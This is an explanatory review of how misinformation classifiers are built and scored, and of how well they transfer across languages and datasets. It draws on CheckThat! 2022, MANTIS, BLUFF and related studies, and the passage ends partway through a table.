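# Do misinformation classifiers stay reliable in other languages and on incomplete text?

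## How a misinformation classifier is built and scored

A misinformation classifier is a program that assigns a news text a label such as "real" or "fake", usually based on the text alone. Researchers build these programs because checking by hand is slow. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) that a professional fact-checker can spend several hours or days on one claim. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), Verma timed a simple classifier that processed about 3,000 articles a second on a single processor.

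Developers have trained most misinformation classifiers on complete English articles, but people also use them on other languages, bare headlines, cut-off articles, scanned pages and text that mixes scripts. The reliability of a classifier's labels on such text depends on what it learned in training, and a high published score may be weak evidence of what it learned.

### From labelled articles to a verdict

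A developer starts with a dataset of labeled texts, sets part of it aside for testing (often a fifth), and trains the model on the rest. Haroon (2026) did this for Urdu and English news in *When Benchmarks Mislead*.

The text is first split into tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model reads as single units. Common words tend to be single tokens, and rare ones break into several. One of Haroon's datasets was ISOT, an English collection for comparing articles from the news agency Reuters with articles from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. The average ISOT article in the sample had 412 words and 558 tokens.

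The tokens then go into an encoder, a language model that turns text into numbers. Haroon used the smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa, which produces a list of 768 numbers for each token. The classifier uses only the list for a special marker at the start of the text. The encoder computes that list from all the tokens it receives, so the list can represent the whole text. A small classifying layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a last step converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights in this layer, and usually in the encoder too, so that texts labeled "fake" get high scores and texts labeled "real" get low ones.

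To turn a score into a label, someone must choose a threshold, 0.5 by default, above which the program outputs "fake". Lowering the threshold catches more false articles but also mislabels more true ones.

Every encoder of this kind has an input window, the maximum number of tokens it can process. The program cuts off any text beyond that limit, so many classifiers described as "trained on full articles" were trained only on the openings. Haroon set the window to 256 tokens and wrote that this covers about 90 percent of the texts. That is true of the Urdu dataset Ax-to-Grind, where 90 percent of articles have 193 tokens or fewer, but not of the English datasets. Articles in WELFake, which merges four older sources, average 1,127 tokens, so the model received less than a quarter of a typical article. For ISOT, it received less than half.

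Cutting off the end of an article may not lower a classifier's score on a familiar dataset. Verma doubled the window from 256 to 512 tokens for a model trained and tested on ISOT, and its score moved from 0.9993 to 0.9994 on a scale from 0 to 1. The opening of an ISOT article was enough to predict its label, but this doesn't show that it was enough to judge whether the article was true.

### One encoder for many languages

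Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues introduced XLM-RoBERTa in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). They trained it on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages by hiding some of the tokens in a passage and having the model predict them from the rest. This requires no translations or labels. All the languages share one vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and one set of weights, and the model tends to represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, even when their languages differ.

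That makes cross-lingual transfer possible. *Analyzing Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer in Supervised NLP Tasks* (2021) describes the procedure. Developers take an encoder trained on many languages, train it further on labelled texts in one language, and then test it unchanged on texts in another, without using any labelled examples from that second language. Suppose the classifying layer has learned a boundary between true and false English articles. If the encoder places a Swahili article close to where it would place the English version, the same boundary should classify it correctly.

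How well a model transfers what it learns from one language to another varies. Conneau and colleagues tested their larger model on XNLI, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. With training labels only in English, it averaged 80.9 percent accuracy across languages, 14.6 points above an earlier multilingual encoder. But an XNLI question can be answered from the two sentences alone, while a question about news often requires outside information. The web also holds far less text in low-resource languages such as Swahili than in English, and the team found that an encoder usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text to learn a language. Languages also share the model's limited capacity. When the team went from 7 languages to 100 without enlarging the model, XNLI accuracy fell from 71.8 to 67.7 percent, a loss that a larger model can reduce.

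Developers can use machine translation to handle other languages, either by translating incoming texts into English and running an English classifier on them, or by translating the English training set into the target language and training a classifier on the result. With both methods, translation errors can affect the classifier's verdict.

### Who decides what counts as fake

A classifier learns to reproduce its labels, so it matters who made them and how. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) sorts labelling methods by whether an expert judges a publisher, an article or a single claim.

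Publisher labels take the least work to produce. A rating site such as Media Bias/Fact Check assesses a news outlet, and every article from that outlet gets the same rating. Verhoeven and colleagues labeled 4.2 million articles this way from ratings of 488 publishers. These labels are noisy, however. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) describes a Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was accurate and similar to coverage on well-rated sites that day, but it was labeled "unreliable" because the Daily Mail was. When Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from across their publisher categories, they judged only 30 to be probably or almost certainly not credible. Of those 30, 26 came from outlets rated as questionable or conspiratorial, so publisher ratings are an informative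 but imprecise guide to the credibility of individual articles.

A model trained on such labels often learns to recognise the publisher. Zhou and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the labels among news sites, so that they no longer reflected reliability. A model that read titles and articles still matched the shuffled labels 95.04 percent of the time, which it could only do by identifying the site. It matched the real labels 96.94 percent of the time. With real labels and sites absent from training, accuracy dropped to 80.36 percent on average. Chance would give 50 percent, so some of what the model learned did carry over to new sites, but accuracy ranged from above 90 percent to below 60 depending on which sites the team held out.

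To label an article, an expert judges the whole text. *Overview of the CLEF--2021 CheckThat! Lab* (2021) describes a 2021 competition whose organisers gathered 900 training articles and 354 test articles from 11 fact-checking websites. Each site had its own rating terms, which the organisers merged into "false", "partially false", "true" and "other". The dataset is small because expert labelling is expensive. Each article gets only one label, though it may contain twenty true statements and one false one.

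Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and a model can learn their choices. On FakeNewsNet, a dataset drawn largely from the celebrity-news checker GossipCop, Zhou and colleagues found that a model that only weighed the words in titles reached about 78 percent accuracy, while a far more powerful encoder given the full article reached 81 percent. The words that pointed most strongly to "unreliable" included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Verhoeven and colleagues point out that the makers of some datasets check only the false articles by hand and take the true ones from a few mainstream outlets, so a model can again use the publisher as a clue.

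Claim labels are the most exact. A fact-checker takes one statement, looks for evidence and rates it. The best-known collection, LIAR, holds about 12,800 short statements from the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, rated on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Classifiers usually need two classes, and researchers reduce the six ratings to two in different ways. Verma counted "barely true" as fake and "half true" as real. Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, dropped both, which makes the test easier even though it is still called LIAR. Claim datasets also leave out most opinion and speculation because nobody can verify them, but both are common in real news feeds.

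Some labels are assigned without a person judging the text. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017) describes a dataset labelled by an automatic tool, BS Detector, and warns that a model trained on that dataset learns the tool's settings.

### What the text cannot settle

Even with perfect labels, a claim's wording may not show whether it is false. Guo and colleagues reproduce an example from a 2020 debate, in which Donald Trump said that he had "brought back 700,000" manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back none. PolitiFact rated this false. The gain under Trump before the pandemic was about 450,000, and the gain under the earlier administration was 916,000, counting from the start of the recovery. Changing 700,000 to 450,000 in Trump's claim would not alter its style, grammar or tone.

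Text alone often does not settle whether a claim is true. A classifier that reads only the text, unlike a system that searches for outside evidence, can pick up signs that tend to accompany falsehood, such as sensational wording. These signs have some value for human-written news but fail when false text is well written. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed that language models write in the same style whether the content is true or false, so style can help to trace where a text came from but does not show whether it is right. Large models store many facts from their training, which can make up for some of the missing evidence. But *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026), which tests a method that estimates truthfulness from a model's internal activity, still reports that a method confined to the claim's own words cannot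 recover verdicts that rest on outside evidence.

### Precision, recall and macro-F1

Researchers usually treat "fake" as the class to detect. A true positive is then a fake article that the classifier flags, and a false positive is a true article that it flags by mistake. A false negative is a fake article that slips through. Four measures follow:

- Precision is the share of flagged articles that really are fake.
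- Recall is the share of fake articles that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of true articles that it flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever either of them is low.

One of Verma's simpler models flagged 3,536 of 3,580 fake ISOT articles and 24 of 4,186 true ones. Its precision was 0.993 (3,536 / 3,560), its recall was 0.988 and its false-positive rate was 0.6 percent. If a platform acted on these labels, readers might never see the 24 true articles.

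F1 for "fake" ignores how well the classifier recognises true articles. Macro-F1 repairs this by computing F1 for each class in turn and averaging. Take a useless model that calls every article fake, and a test set of 50 fake and 50 real articles:

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Real | 0 (by convention; it never predicts "real") | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two | | | 0.33 (macro-F1) |

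On a balanced two-class test, a model that labels every article "fake" has an accuracy of 0.50 and a false-positive rate of 100 percent. Its F1 for "fake" is 0.67, which could look respectable if published alone. A model stuck on either label gets a macro-F1 of about 0.33 on such a test, which is a useful check on published figures. A macro-F1 near zero would mean that the model got nearly every article wrong in both classes.

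F1 scores are hard to compare between studies for two reasons. First, Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that researchers use two different formulas for macro F1. Some average the F1 scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall first and then combine them. The results can differ by as much as 0.5, although they agree in the example above. Second, F1 depends on the mix of classes. If only 10 of the 100 articles were fake, the same always-fake model would score 0.18 for "fake" instead of 0.67. For this reason, Verhoeven and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification, and is less sensitive to the class mix.

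### In-domain and cross-dataset tests

The most common test is in-domain, meaning that the held-out articles come from the same dataset as the training articles. A cross-dataset test uses articles that other people collected from other sources. A classifier can score much higher on the in-domain test, because any shortcut it learns (a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with truth) works equally well on the held-out articles from that dataset.

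Verma found a gap even within ISOT. DistilBERT, a small encoder trained on articles about some topics, scored an F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles from the same pool but only 0.26 on articles about other topics. There it caught almost every fake article but also flagged about 77 percent of the true ones. The drop was partly due to the threshold. The best possible threshold would have raised F1 to 0.80, but finding it requires labelled articles on the new topics. Iceland trained twelve models on titles or statements from each of five datasets in turn and tested them on the other four. Encoders that reached at least 98 percent accuracy on ISOT mostly fell to F1 scores near 50 out of 100 on other datasets, while some older, simpler methods declined less.

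A cross-dataset test usually changes more than one thing at once. When Verma moved models from the ISOT dataset to LIAR, none did better than labeling every item real. But LIAR texts average 18 words and ISOT texts 415, so both the sources and the text length had changed. Tests in other languages have a similar problem. *MANTIS* (2026), a set of stress tests for fake-news classifiers, measures transfer to another language on 1,350 items from the Chinese dataset Weibo21, none of which appear in training. A poor result there could come from the change of language or from the way Weibo21's compilers built the dataset.

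Separating these causes requires tests that use the same articles and labels but change one property at a time. Translating the articles changes their language, and cutting them to a headline or first paragraph makes them incomplete. Typing errors, scanning errors and page clutter add noise, which damages the text without necessarily removing any of it. A misspelt Hindi headline in Latin letters combines all three, so if the classifier gets it wrong, that result isn't enough to tell which one caused the error.

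## Trained on English, tested on German and Chinese

CheckThat! is a yearly competition in automated fact-checking at the European conference CLEF. In the 2021 round, teams had to sort English news articles into four classes. In 2022 the organisers added a German test but no German training articles, so teams had to rely on what their systems learned from English. Köhler, Shahi and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Overview of the CLEF-2022 CheckThat! Lab*.

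### CheckThat! 2022: low scores in both languages

Each label describes an article's main claim. "False" means the claim is untrue, and "true" means its primary elements are demonstrably true. "Partially false" covers mixtures of true and false information, including claims that fact-checkers had rated "mostly true" or "misleading". "Other" is for disputed or unproven claims. Teams received 900 English articles for training and 364 for development, and about half of the teams added their own training data. The test sets contained 612 English and 586 German articles.

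The best English system, from the team iCompass, reached a macro-F1 of 0.339, and the best German one, from ur-iw-hnt, reached 0.290. (The 0.242 given for German in the overview's abstract is the score of the organisers' baseline system.) Both scores are low. Picking one of the four labels at random would score about 0.21 on the English test and 0.23 on the German one, and seven of the eight German entries did no better than that. One entry's scores exactly match those from labelling every German article "false". Most teams used small encoders that are now several years old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

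The scores of 0.339 on English and 0.290 on German came from different teams, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of changing language. iCompass, which scored 0.339, did not enter the German test, and ur-iw-hnt, which scored 0.290, did slightly worse on English (0.283). Of the seven teams that entered both tests, five scored lower on German. The largest drop was from 0.323 to 0.186, by a team that used a different encoder for each language.

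The organisers' baseline allows a closer comparison, because the organisers used the same English model throughout and machine-translated the German articles into English. It scored 0.42 on a held-out tenth of the training articles, 0.312 on the new English test and 0.242 on the German one. The score fell more between the held-out articles and the English test than between the English and German tests.

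Even the drop from 0.312 to 0.242 may not be due to language, because the mix of labels changed too:

| Label | English training | English test | German test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 52% | 51% | 33% |
| True | 16% | 34% | 41% |
| Partially false | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| Other | 8% | 5% | 9% |

A model trained mostly on false articles tends to label uncertain cases false. This raises its score on the English test, where half the articles are false, and lowers it on the German test, where a third are. The English and German articles also differed in source and subject. The German articles came from reports on seven fact-checking sites, and only one of these, AFP, also supplied English articles. One German example alleges a secret plan to replace Olaf Scholz as chancellor, while an English one reports that Quebec's liquor stores will require vaccine passports. The systems in the competition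 performed poorly in both languages, but the results could not show how much of the shortfall in German was due to the language rather than to these other differences.

### MANTIS: from celebrity gossip to Weibo

*MANTIS* tests a wider gap, from English celebrity news to Chinese social media posts. Its model, also called MANTIS, is built on Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model from Meta. The researchers trained it on 6,332 articles from the GossipCop dataset, half real and half fake. For each article, they prepared six rewrites that kept the facts but changed the presentation. At each training step, the program picked the rewrite on which the model was currently doing worst and trained the model on it together with the original.

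They compared MANTIS with AdSent, a classifier that Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) built from the same Llama model in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*. AdSent is trained on articles rewritten in a neutral tone, and it rewrites each new article the same way before judging it. This extra step takes a lot of computation. In the Chinese test, AdSent took 14 hours of graphics-processor time and MANTIS took 10 minutes.

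The test set held 675 real and 675 fake posts from the Chinese dataset Weibo21, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. MANTIS reached 61.3 percent and AdSent 58.7. Guessing on 1,350 posts would rarely give a score more than three points from 50, so both models had learned something that carried over to Chinese. MANTIS's lead amounts to about 35 posts and could be partly luck. On held-out GossipCop articles, where guessing also gives 50 percent, MANTIS had scored 78.6 percent and AdSent 79.4. MANTIS therefore kept about 11 of its 29 points above guessing, and AdSent about 9 of 29. Even MANTIS got about 39 of every 100 Chinese posts wrong, which makes it too unreliable to act on without a human check.

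The researchers then had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrite the Chinese posts in three ways. The style rewrites made fake posts read like mainstream news and real ones like a tabloid. The emotion rewrites made fake posts neutral and real ones more emotional. The framing rewrites presented fake posts as public information and real ones as bids for attention. All three push a model that judges by tone towards the wrong answer. Two people checked 60 rewrites, half of them Chinese, and found that 58 preserved the factual claims. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the original Llama model, which had no training on GossipCop, for comparison:

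| Version of the posts | MANTIS | AdSent | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.3 | 58.7 | 67.0 |
| Style rewritten | 60.1 | 59.6 | 49.1 |
| Emotion rewritten | 57.6 | 55.9 | 43.2 |
| Framing rewritten | 61.1 | 59.7 | 36.0 |
| Correct verdicts that at least one rewrite overturned | 18.8 | 29.4 | 62.6 |

AdSent's accuracy barely changed, and rose on two of the rewrites, even though rewriting overturned 29 percent of its correct verdicts. Accuracy stayed about the same because other verdicts changed from wrong to right. Measuring accuracy separately on each version can therefore make a classifier look more consistent than it is.

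Llama without any GossipCop training scored 67 percent on the original posts, better than either model trained on GossipCop. On posts with rewritten framing it fell to 36 percent, far below guessing, which suggests that it had relied heavily on how the posts were presented. Training on English gossip apparently made the models somewhat less accurate on Chinese news but more stable. Weibo21 has been public since 2021, so the training data of general models may include some of the original posts.

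### Separating language from everything else

The move from English to Chinese may not explain all of the fall from 78.6 to 61.3 percent, because topic, genre and labelling changed at the same time. *MANTIS* partly acknowledges this by naming changes in language, domain and topic.

The topic changed from celebrities to nine subjects, including health, finance, disasters and the military. Only 150 of the 1,350 posts were about entertainment. The genre changed from web articles to posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform.

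The labels also came from different procedures. GossipCop, the fact-checking site behind the dataset, scored stories from 0 to 10, and *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) labeled those below 5 as fake. Almost 90 percent of the site's stories scored below 5, leaving few true ones, so the paper added articles from a single outlet, E! Online, and counted them all as real. The fake stories came from 209 publishers. A model can therefore do well on GossipCop by learning to recognize E! Online articles, which doesn't help it on Weibo.

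Finding the fake articles also involved some guesswork. When GossipCop did not link to the story it had checked, the team searched the web using the words in GossipCop's own headline. Those headlines stated the correction, as in "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report", so the team first removed negative words such as "NOT".

Nan, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *MDFEND*, built Weibo21 from fake posts identified in official rulings by Weibo's management centre and real posts from a verification service called NewsVerify. Models trained on Weibo21 can predict these labels well from the text of the posts, though they may be relying partly on shortcuts. In their tests, an ordinary Chinese encoder reached an F1 of 0.88 and their own model reached 0.91.

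A change of dataset can matter this much even when the language stays the same. Tahmasebi and colleagues tested SheepDog, a detector trained to ignore publishers' writing styles, on two English collections that both cover mainly politics. Its accuracy was 90 percent on the collection it was trained on and 67 percent on the other, a larger drop than MANTIS had between English and Chinese. Results from the Llama model that was not trained for this task also suggest that language is not the main obstacle. It scored 55.9 percent on English GossipCop articles and 67.0 percent on Chinese Weibo posts, even though its training data contained far more English than Chinese.

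A cleaner design would cross the two datasets with the two languages. *MANTIS* gives its model's accuracy for two of the four combinations:

| | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GossipCop articles | 78.6% | not tested |
| Weibo21 posts | not tested | 61.3% |

To fill the empty cells, researchers would translate the GossipCop test articles into Chinese and the Weibo posts into English, keeping every label. If accuracy stayed near 79 percent on the Chinese GossipCop articles and near 61 percent on the English Weibo posts, the dataset would explain the fall. The opposite pattern would point to language. Translation alters a text, so the researchers would also need to translate some English articles into Chinese and back to measure how much translation alone lowers accuracy.

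Three more tests could help break down the dataset's effect. Scoring the 150 entertainment posts separately would hold the topic roughly steady, and cutting GossipCop articles to the length of a post would remove one genre difference. To make the labels comparable, one group of fact-checkers would have to relabel a sample from both datasets by the same rules. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Classification Approaches Enabling Topic Discovery for Multilingual Social Media Data* (2026) takes a similar approach to a simpler question, whether a tweet is relevant to a topic. Its test set has 750 labelled tweets each in English, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, all written in those languages rather than translated.

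### Arabic, Turkish and Polish

One study does include a language pair with matching data. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Misinformation Detection*, Ozcelik, Yenicesu and colleagues trained three multilingual encoders on social media posts in one language and tested them on another. They divided each score by that of the same encoder trained in the target language, so 80 percent means the English-trained encoder did 80 percent as well.

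Models trained on English scored 80 to 90 percent as high as models trained on the target language in Turkish, 23 to 49 percent as high in Polish and 9 to 39 percent as high in Arabic. Polish is related to English and Turkish is not, so how closely the languages are related cannot explain this order. The English and Turkish posts both came from the MiDe-22 dataset and covered the same mix of topics (the war in Ukraine, Covid-19 and refugees). The Polish and Arabic posts came from other collections and covered only Covid-19. Ozcelik and colleagues conclude that similar subject matter is more important than similar language.

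The Turkish figures support that conclusion, but some of the others are hard to interpret because the classes are uneven. The researchers used weighted F1, which gives the larger class more weight, so a model can score well by always choosing that class. Of the 116 Polish test posts, 95 were true. Calling them all true would keep 93 to 96 percent of the local score, depending on the encoder. Models trained on Arabic kept 92 to 95 percent on the Polish posts, so their high scores may not reflect any transfer. The Turkish result passes the same check, since calling every Turkish post false would keep only 67 to 68 percent. In Arabic, calling every post false would keep 76 percent, much more than the English-trained models kept.

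The study covers only five languages and its datasets are mostly unmatched, so it cannot show which languages are inherently hard. BLUFF, a test by Lucas et al. (2026), covers many more languages.

### Translating first, or training on many languages

Machine translation can be applied to the incoming texts, translating them into English (translate-test), or to the English training set, translating it into the target language (translate-train). An alternative to both is a multilingual encoder that reads the original text.

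Translating the test articles into English (translate-test) worked best in the German test of CheckThat! 2022. The winning team put the German articles through Google Translate, shortened them with a summarising program and gave the result to an English encoder. The organisers' baseline, which also translated the articles, would have come second. The best entry that used a multilingual encoder scored 0.225, and a team that translated the training articles into German scored 0.195. This is weak evidence that translation itself helps, because the winner's advantage may also have come from its larger encoder or its summaries.

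*Multilingual Fake News Detection* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2024), a broader comparison, reached the opposite conclusion. On two datasets covering English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Vietnamese, multilingual models outperformed translation-based strategies, and training on several languages at once was effective. This is better evidence because the researchers set out to compare the methods, whereas the CheckThat! teams differed in many ways besides method.

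The two results may be compatible. The organisers gave the CheckThat! teams no labelled German articles, so a multilingual encoder could not learn from German examples. Machine translation also works well for German. Where labelled articles exist in several languages, a multilingual model can train on all of them without a translation step that adds errors.

Translation may still be useful where an encoder knows a language poorly. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study of toxic-language classifiers, cites earlier work in which translate-test with modern translation systems was competitive for low-resource languages and those distant from English. Insults usually survive translation, though, and a misinformation classifier may depend on subtler signs of tone that translation may lose.

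To measure how much tone can matter within English, Tahmasebi and colleagues told a language model to make real political articles more negative and fake ones more positive without changing any facts. The macro-F1 of RoBERTa, a widely used English encoder, fell from 81 to 60 percent. A translation system that softens angry wording or makes a plain report sound dramatic could also change a classifier's verdicts, even if it keeps every fact right. Developers who translate first therefore need to test the translator and the classifier together, on texts originally written in the target language.

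## A test in 78 languages

In *BLUFF*, Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 201,279 samples in 78 languages (79 according to the abstract) to cover languages that have little digital text. They class 20 of the languages as high-resource and 58 as low-resource, a broad group that includes Danish and Swedish as well as Igbo and Fula. Each sample is one claim or story, presented as a news article and as a social media post, with both versions in two languages.

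### Where the texts came from

The part of the dataset that the paper calls human-written has 122,836 samples in 57 languages, supplied by fact-checking organisations. One source, listed as Propaganda Diary, accounts for 64 percent of them and the news agency AFP for another 14 percent. Many claims existed only as a post or only in an article, so the team had a language model write the missing version. The team also machine-translated the material, and people wrote only 21 percent of the texts in this part.

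Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, and 94.4 percent of these samples are labeled "fake". Only 2,073 samples, or 1.7 percent, are labeled "real". Nearly all of those are in English, Korean or Spanish, and none are in an identified low-resource language. Hungarian and Slovak account for 88 percent of the human-written samples in low-resource languages. The other low-resource languages have 3,630 in total, with none in Swahili, Hausa, Amharic or Zulu.

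The crawler also saved the fact-checkers' own articles. If the training data included these under the label "fake", a classifier could learn to recognise debunking articles instead of false ones.

The other 78,443 samples, in 71 languages, began as news articles, almost half of them from CNN. Nineteen language models edited the articles. To make a "real" sample, a model reworded the article but kept its facts, and to make a "fake" one, it added distortions such as misleading statistics or quotations out of context. The models also translated every sample into or out of English. Automatic checks then removed more than half of the output, leaving 41,779 real and 36,664 fake samples. Only 14 real samples in Igbo passed, so the team added 300 more.

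Those checks probably made the test easier. A language model rated how manipulated each text was, from 1 to 5, and the team dropped any fake rated 1. The remaining fakes average 4.80 and the real texts 1.04, so subtle distortions are rare. Tone also helps distinguish them, since 70 percent of the fakes are negative, against 19 percent of the real texts. Labeling every negative text fake and every other text real would be right about 76 percent of the time, without checking any claims.

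### The real-or-fake scores

Lucas and colleagues trained ten multilingual encoders to label texts as real or fake, in two settings. The paper's main text describes the first setting as transfer from English, but its appendix lists all 20 high-resource languages as training languages. The size of the training set supports the appendix, because it has 15,968 texts and the team allowed at most 1,000 per language. In the second setting, joint multilingual training, the encoders learned from 38,533 texts in all the languages. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

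| Encoder | High-resource training: high-resource test | High-resource training: low-resource test | Joint training: high-resource test | Joint training: low-resource test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 96.8 | 94.9 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| mDeBERTa | 96.1 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 90.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 93.5 | 84.5 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| InfoXLM | 91.8 | 82.2 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| Twitter-XLM-R | 91.4 | 74.4 | 93.1 | 92.9 |
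| Bernice | 90.5 | 81.5 | 91.3 | 89.2 |
| mBERT | 86.5 | 75.8 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| XLM-V | 80.2 | 61.7 | 83.6 | 64.1 |
| XLM-100 | 47.2 | 38.6 | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| XLM-17 | 44.8 | 38.1 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Average | 81.9 | 72.0 | 84.7 | 81.0 |

The averages of 81.9 and 72.0 differ by 9.9 points. If the appendix is right, the encoders were trained on labelled examples in every high-resource language and in none of the low-resource ones. The gap may then come from the lack of labelled examples in the low-resource languages or from the smaller amount of text in those languages in the encoders' original training, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

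Joint training gave every language some labelled examples, and the gap shrank to 3.7 points. XLM-RoBERTa gained almost ten points on low-resource languages and lost nothing on the others. Part of the gain may come from having more than twice as many training texts. *AZFAKENEWS*, which introduces a collection of Azerbaijani articles, also reports that training in Azerbaijani worked better than using a multilingual model without that training.

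The averages include encoders that did worse than guessing, which would score about 50 on a balanced test. Two older models, XLM-100 and XLM-17, scored below that in the first setting. Without them, the averages rise to 90.9 and 80.4, so a typical working encoder did much better than the original averages, though the gap between the two settings stays at about ten points. InfoXLM scored 91.8 in one setting and 47.7 in the other on the same high-resource languages, which looks more like a failed training run than a difficulty with the languages.

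LaBSE hardly lost anything on low-resource languages. Its developers at Google trained it to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same list of numbers, which suits a benchmark full of translations. Lucas and colleagues also used LaBSE as one of three tools for checking translation quality, so the filtering may have favoured texts that it handles well. XLM-V lost 18.5 points. Which encoder a developer picks therefore matters more here than the average gap between language groups. (Seven small language models that judged the texts from a prompt, without any training for the task, never got above 66.)

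Scores for single languages are less dependable. In Czech, after joint training, mDeBERTa scored 94.9, while mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa, Twitter-XLM-R and LaBSE all scored 49.5. This exact tie suggests that all four gave the same answer to every Czech text. Doing so would produce a score of 49.5 only if about 98 percent of the texts had the same label, but the team says it balanced the labels within each language. Such failures are hard to see in the group figures. LaBSE's published score for high-resource languages after joint training is 97.8, but the mean of its 20 separate language scores is 91.5.

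### The 25-point drop

The abstract's figure for how much detectors lose on low-resource languages, "up to 25.3%", comes from one encoder, XLM-100, on a harder task with eight classes. In this task, a classifier must label a text as real or fake and also label it as the work of a person, a machine, a translation system or a person working with a machine. XLM-100 scored 53.5 on high-resource languages and 28.2 on low-resource ones, a difference of 25.3 percentage points.

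Much of that loss could come from having to identify authorship, which a misinformation classifier doesn't need to do. On the real-or-fake task, XLM-100 lost 8.6 points. The larger version of XLM-RoBERTa, the best encoder on the eight-class task, lost 10.7 points on that task, falling from 66.4 to 55.7.

### Script and language family

Lucas and colleagues also trained encoders on one writing system or language family at a time to see which languages transfer well to each other. Scores averaged 68.8 when the training and test texts shared a script and 52.4 when they did not. For language families, the averages were 66.6 and 51.2. The paper calls script the strongest predictor of successful transfer.

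However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of script. Six of the eleven scripts, including Greek, Thai and Georgian, have only one language each, so "same script" there means the same language. For scripts with several languages, the sizes of the splits suggest that the same-script tests used held-out texts in the languages the encoder had trained on. An encoder has an advantage on languages it has trained on, whatever their script.

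The amount of training data also varied, from 28,829 texts for the Latin script to 798 for Greek. For creole languages, a larger training set helped more than training on the same language family. Ten encoders trained on about 1,200 creole texts averaged only 23 on creole test texts. When trained on the high-resource languages, the same encoders averaged 67 on Haitian Creole and 72 on Papiamento.

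A fairer comparison keeps the training script fixed and changes the target script. Encoders trained on Latin-script languages scored 85 on Latin-script texts, 77 on Cyrillic, 73 on Greek, 71 on Chinese, Japanese and Korean, 63 on Indic scripts and 47 on Arabic. Lucas and colleagues attribute the 30-point gap between Cyrillic and Arabic to the structure that the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets share.

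The rest of the data doesn't fit that explanation well. Arabic-script texts scored no higher than 47 with any training script, including Arabic. Yet after training on the high-resource languages, mDeBERTa scored 100 on Persian, 85.5 on Urdu and 80.0 on Kurdish, all written in Arabic script, but 49.9 on Arabic itself. Three other encoders scored 49.7 or 49.9 on Arabic, which, as with Czech, suggests one-sided labels. The figure of 47 may therefore reflect the make-up of the Arabic test texts more than the script. The paper's comparison of word orders has the same weakness, because Arabic is its only language that puts the verb first.

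Lucas and colleagues give two likely reasons for the weaker results in some languages: how much text in each language the encoder was originally trained on, and how its tokeniser splits words. A tokeniser trained on few words in a script breaks that script's words into many small pieces, which carry less meaning and use up the input window.

XLM-RoBERTa's scores partly fit the first mechanism. Without labelled examples in the language, it scored 93.1 on Danish and 90.4 on Norwegian, but about 50 on Amharic, Burmese and Kurdish. After joint training, it reached 96.5 on Amharic and 91.7 on Burmese. It had evidently learned enough about both languages to separate BLUFF's real texts from its fakes, but needed labelled examples to show it how. Tokenisation alone does not explain the gaps between encoders either. XLM-V, whose developers gave it a vocabulary of about a million tokens so that it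 would split words less, had the widest gap of the ten encoders.

The paper also concludes that grouping languages by script or family beats mixing them at random by 15 to 16 points. Those figures are close to the differences between same-group and cross-group scores, but those differences do not compare two ways of choosing training data. Joint training on all the languages averaged 81.0 on low-resource languages, well above the same-script and same-family averages. On this evidence, a developer should start with labelled texts from as many languages as possible, including the target language.

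### The same encoders on other datasets

All the scores so far come from texts that the same team collected, generated and filtered. Lucas and colleagues also trained encoders only on BLUFF and tested them on datasets that other researchers had built. The best, mDeBERTa, scored 67.3. LaBSE, which had scored highest on BLUFF itself, scored 47.5.

The paper counts 28 outside sources but gives separate scores for only ten. It says the rest share no language with BLUFF, yet most of them are in English, which BLUFF covers. mDeBERTa's overall score of 67.3 is also doubtful. On each of the ten datasets, mDeBERTa has the same score as XLM-100, one of the weakest encoders, and both average 29.0. Those identical results are hard to reconcile with XLM-100's overall score of 28.2. mBERT has the next-best overall score, 64.3, and averages 52.5 across the ten datasets. Twitter-XLM-R has the highest average,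 55.2.

Two of the ten datasets come from work already described. No encoder scored above 50.6 on the CheckThat! 2022 articles or above 49.0 on the English and Turkish posts of MiDe-22.

Five of the datasets contain a single language, which makes it possible to keep the language fixed and change only the collection. These are LaBSE's scores:

| Language | BLUFF texts, after joint training | Outside dataset | Score there |
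|---|---|---|---|
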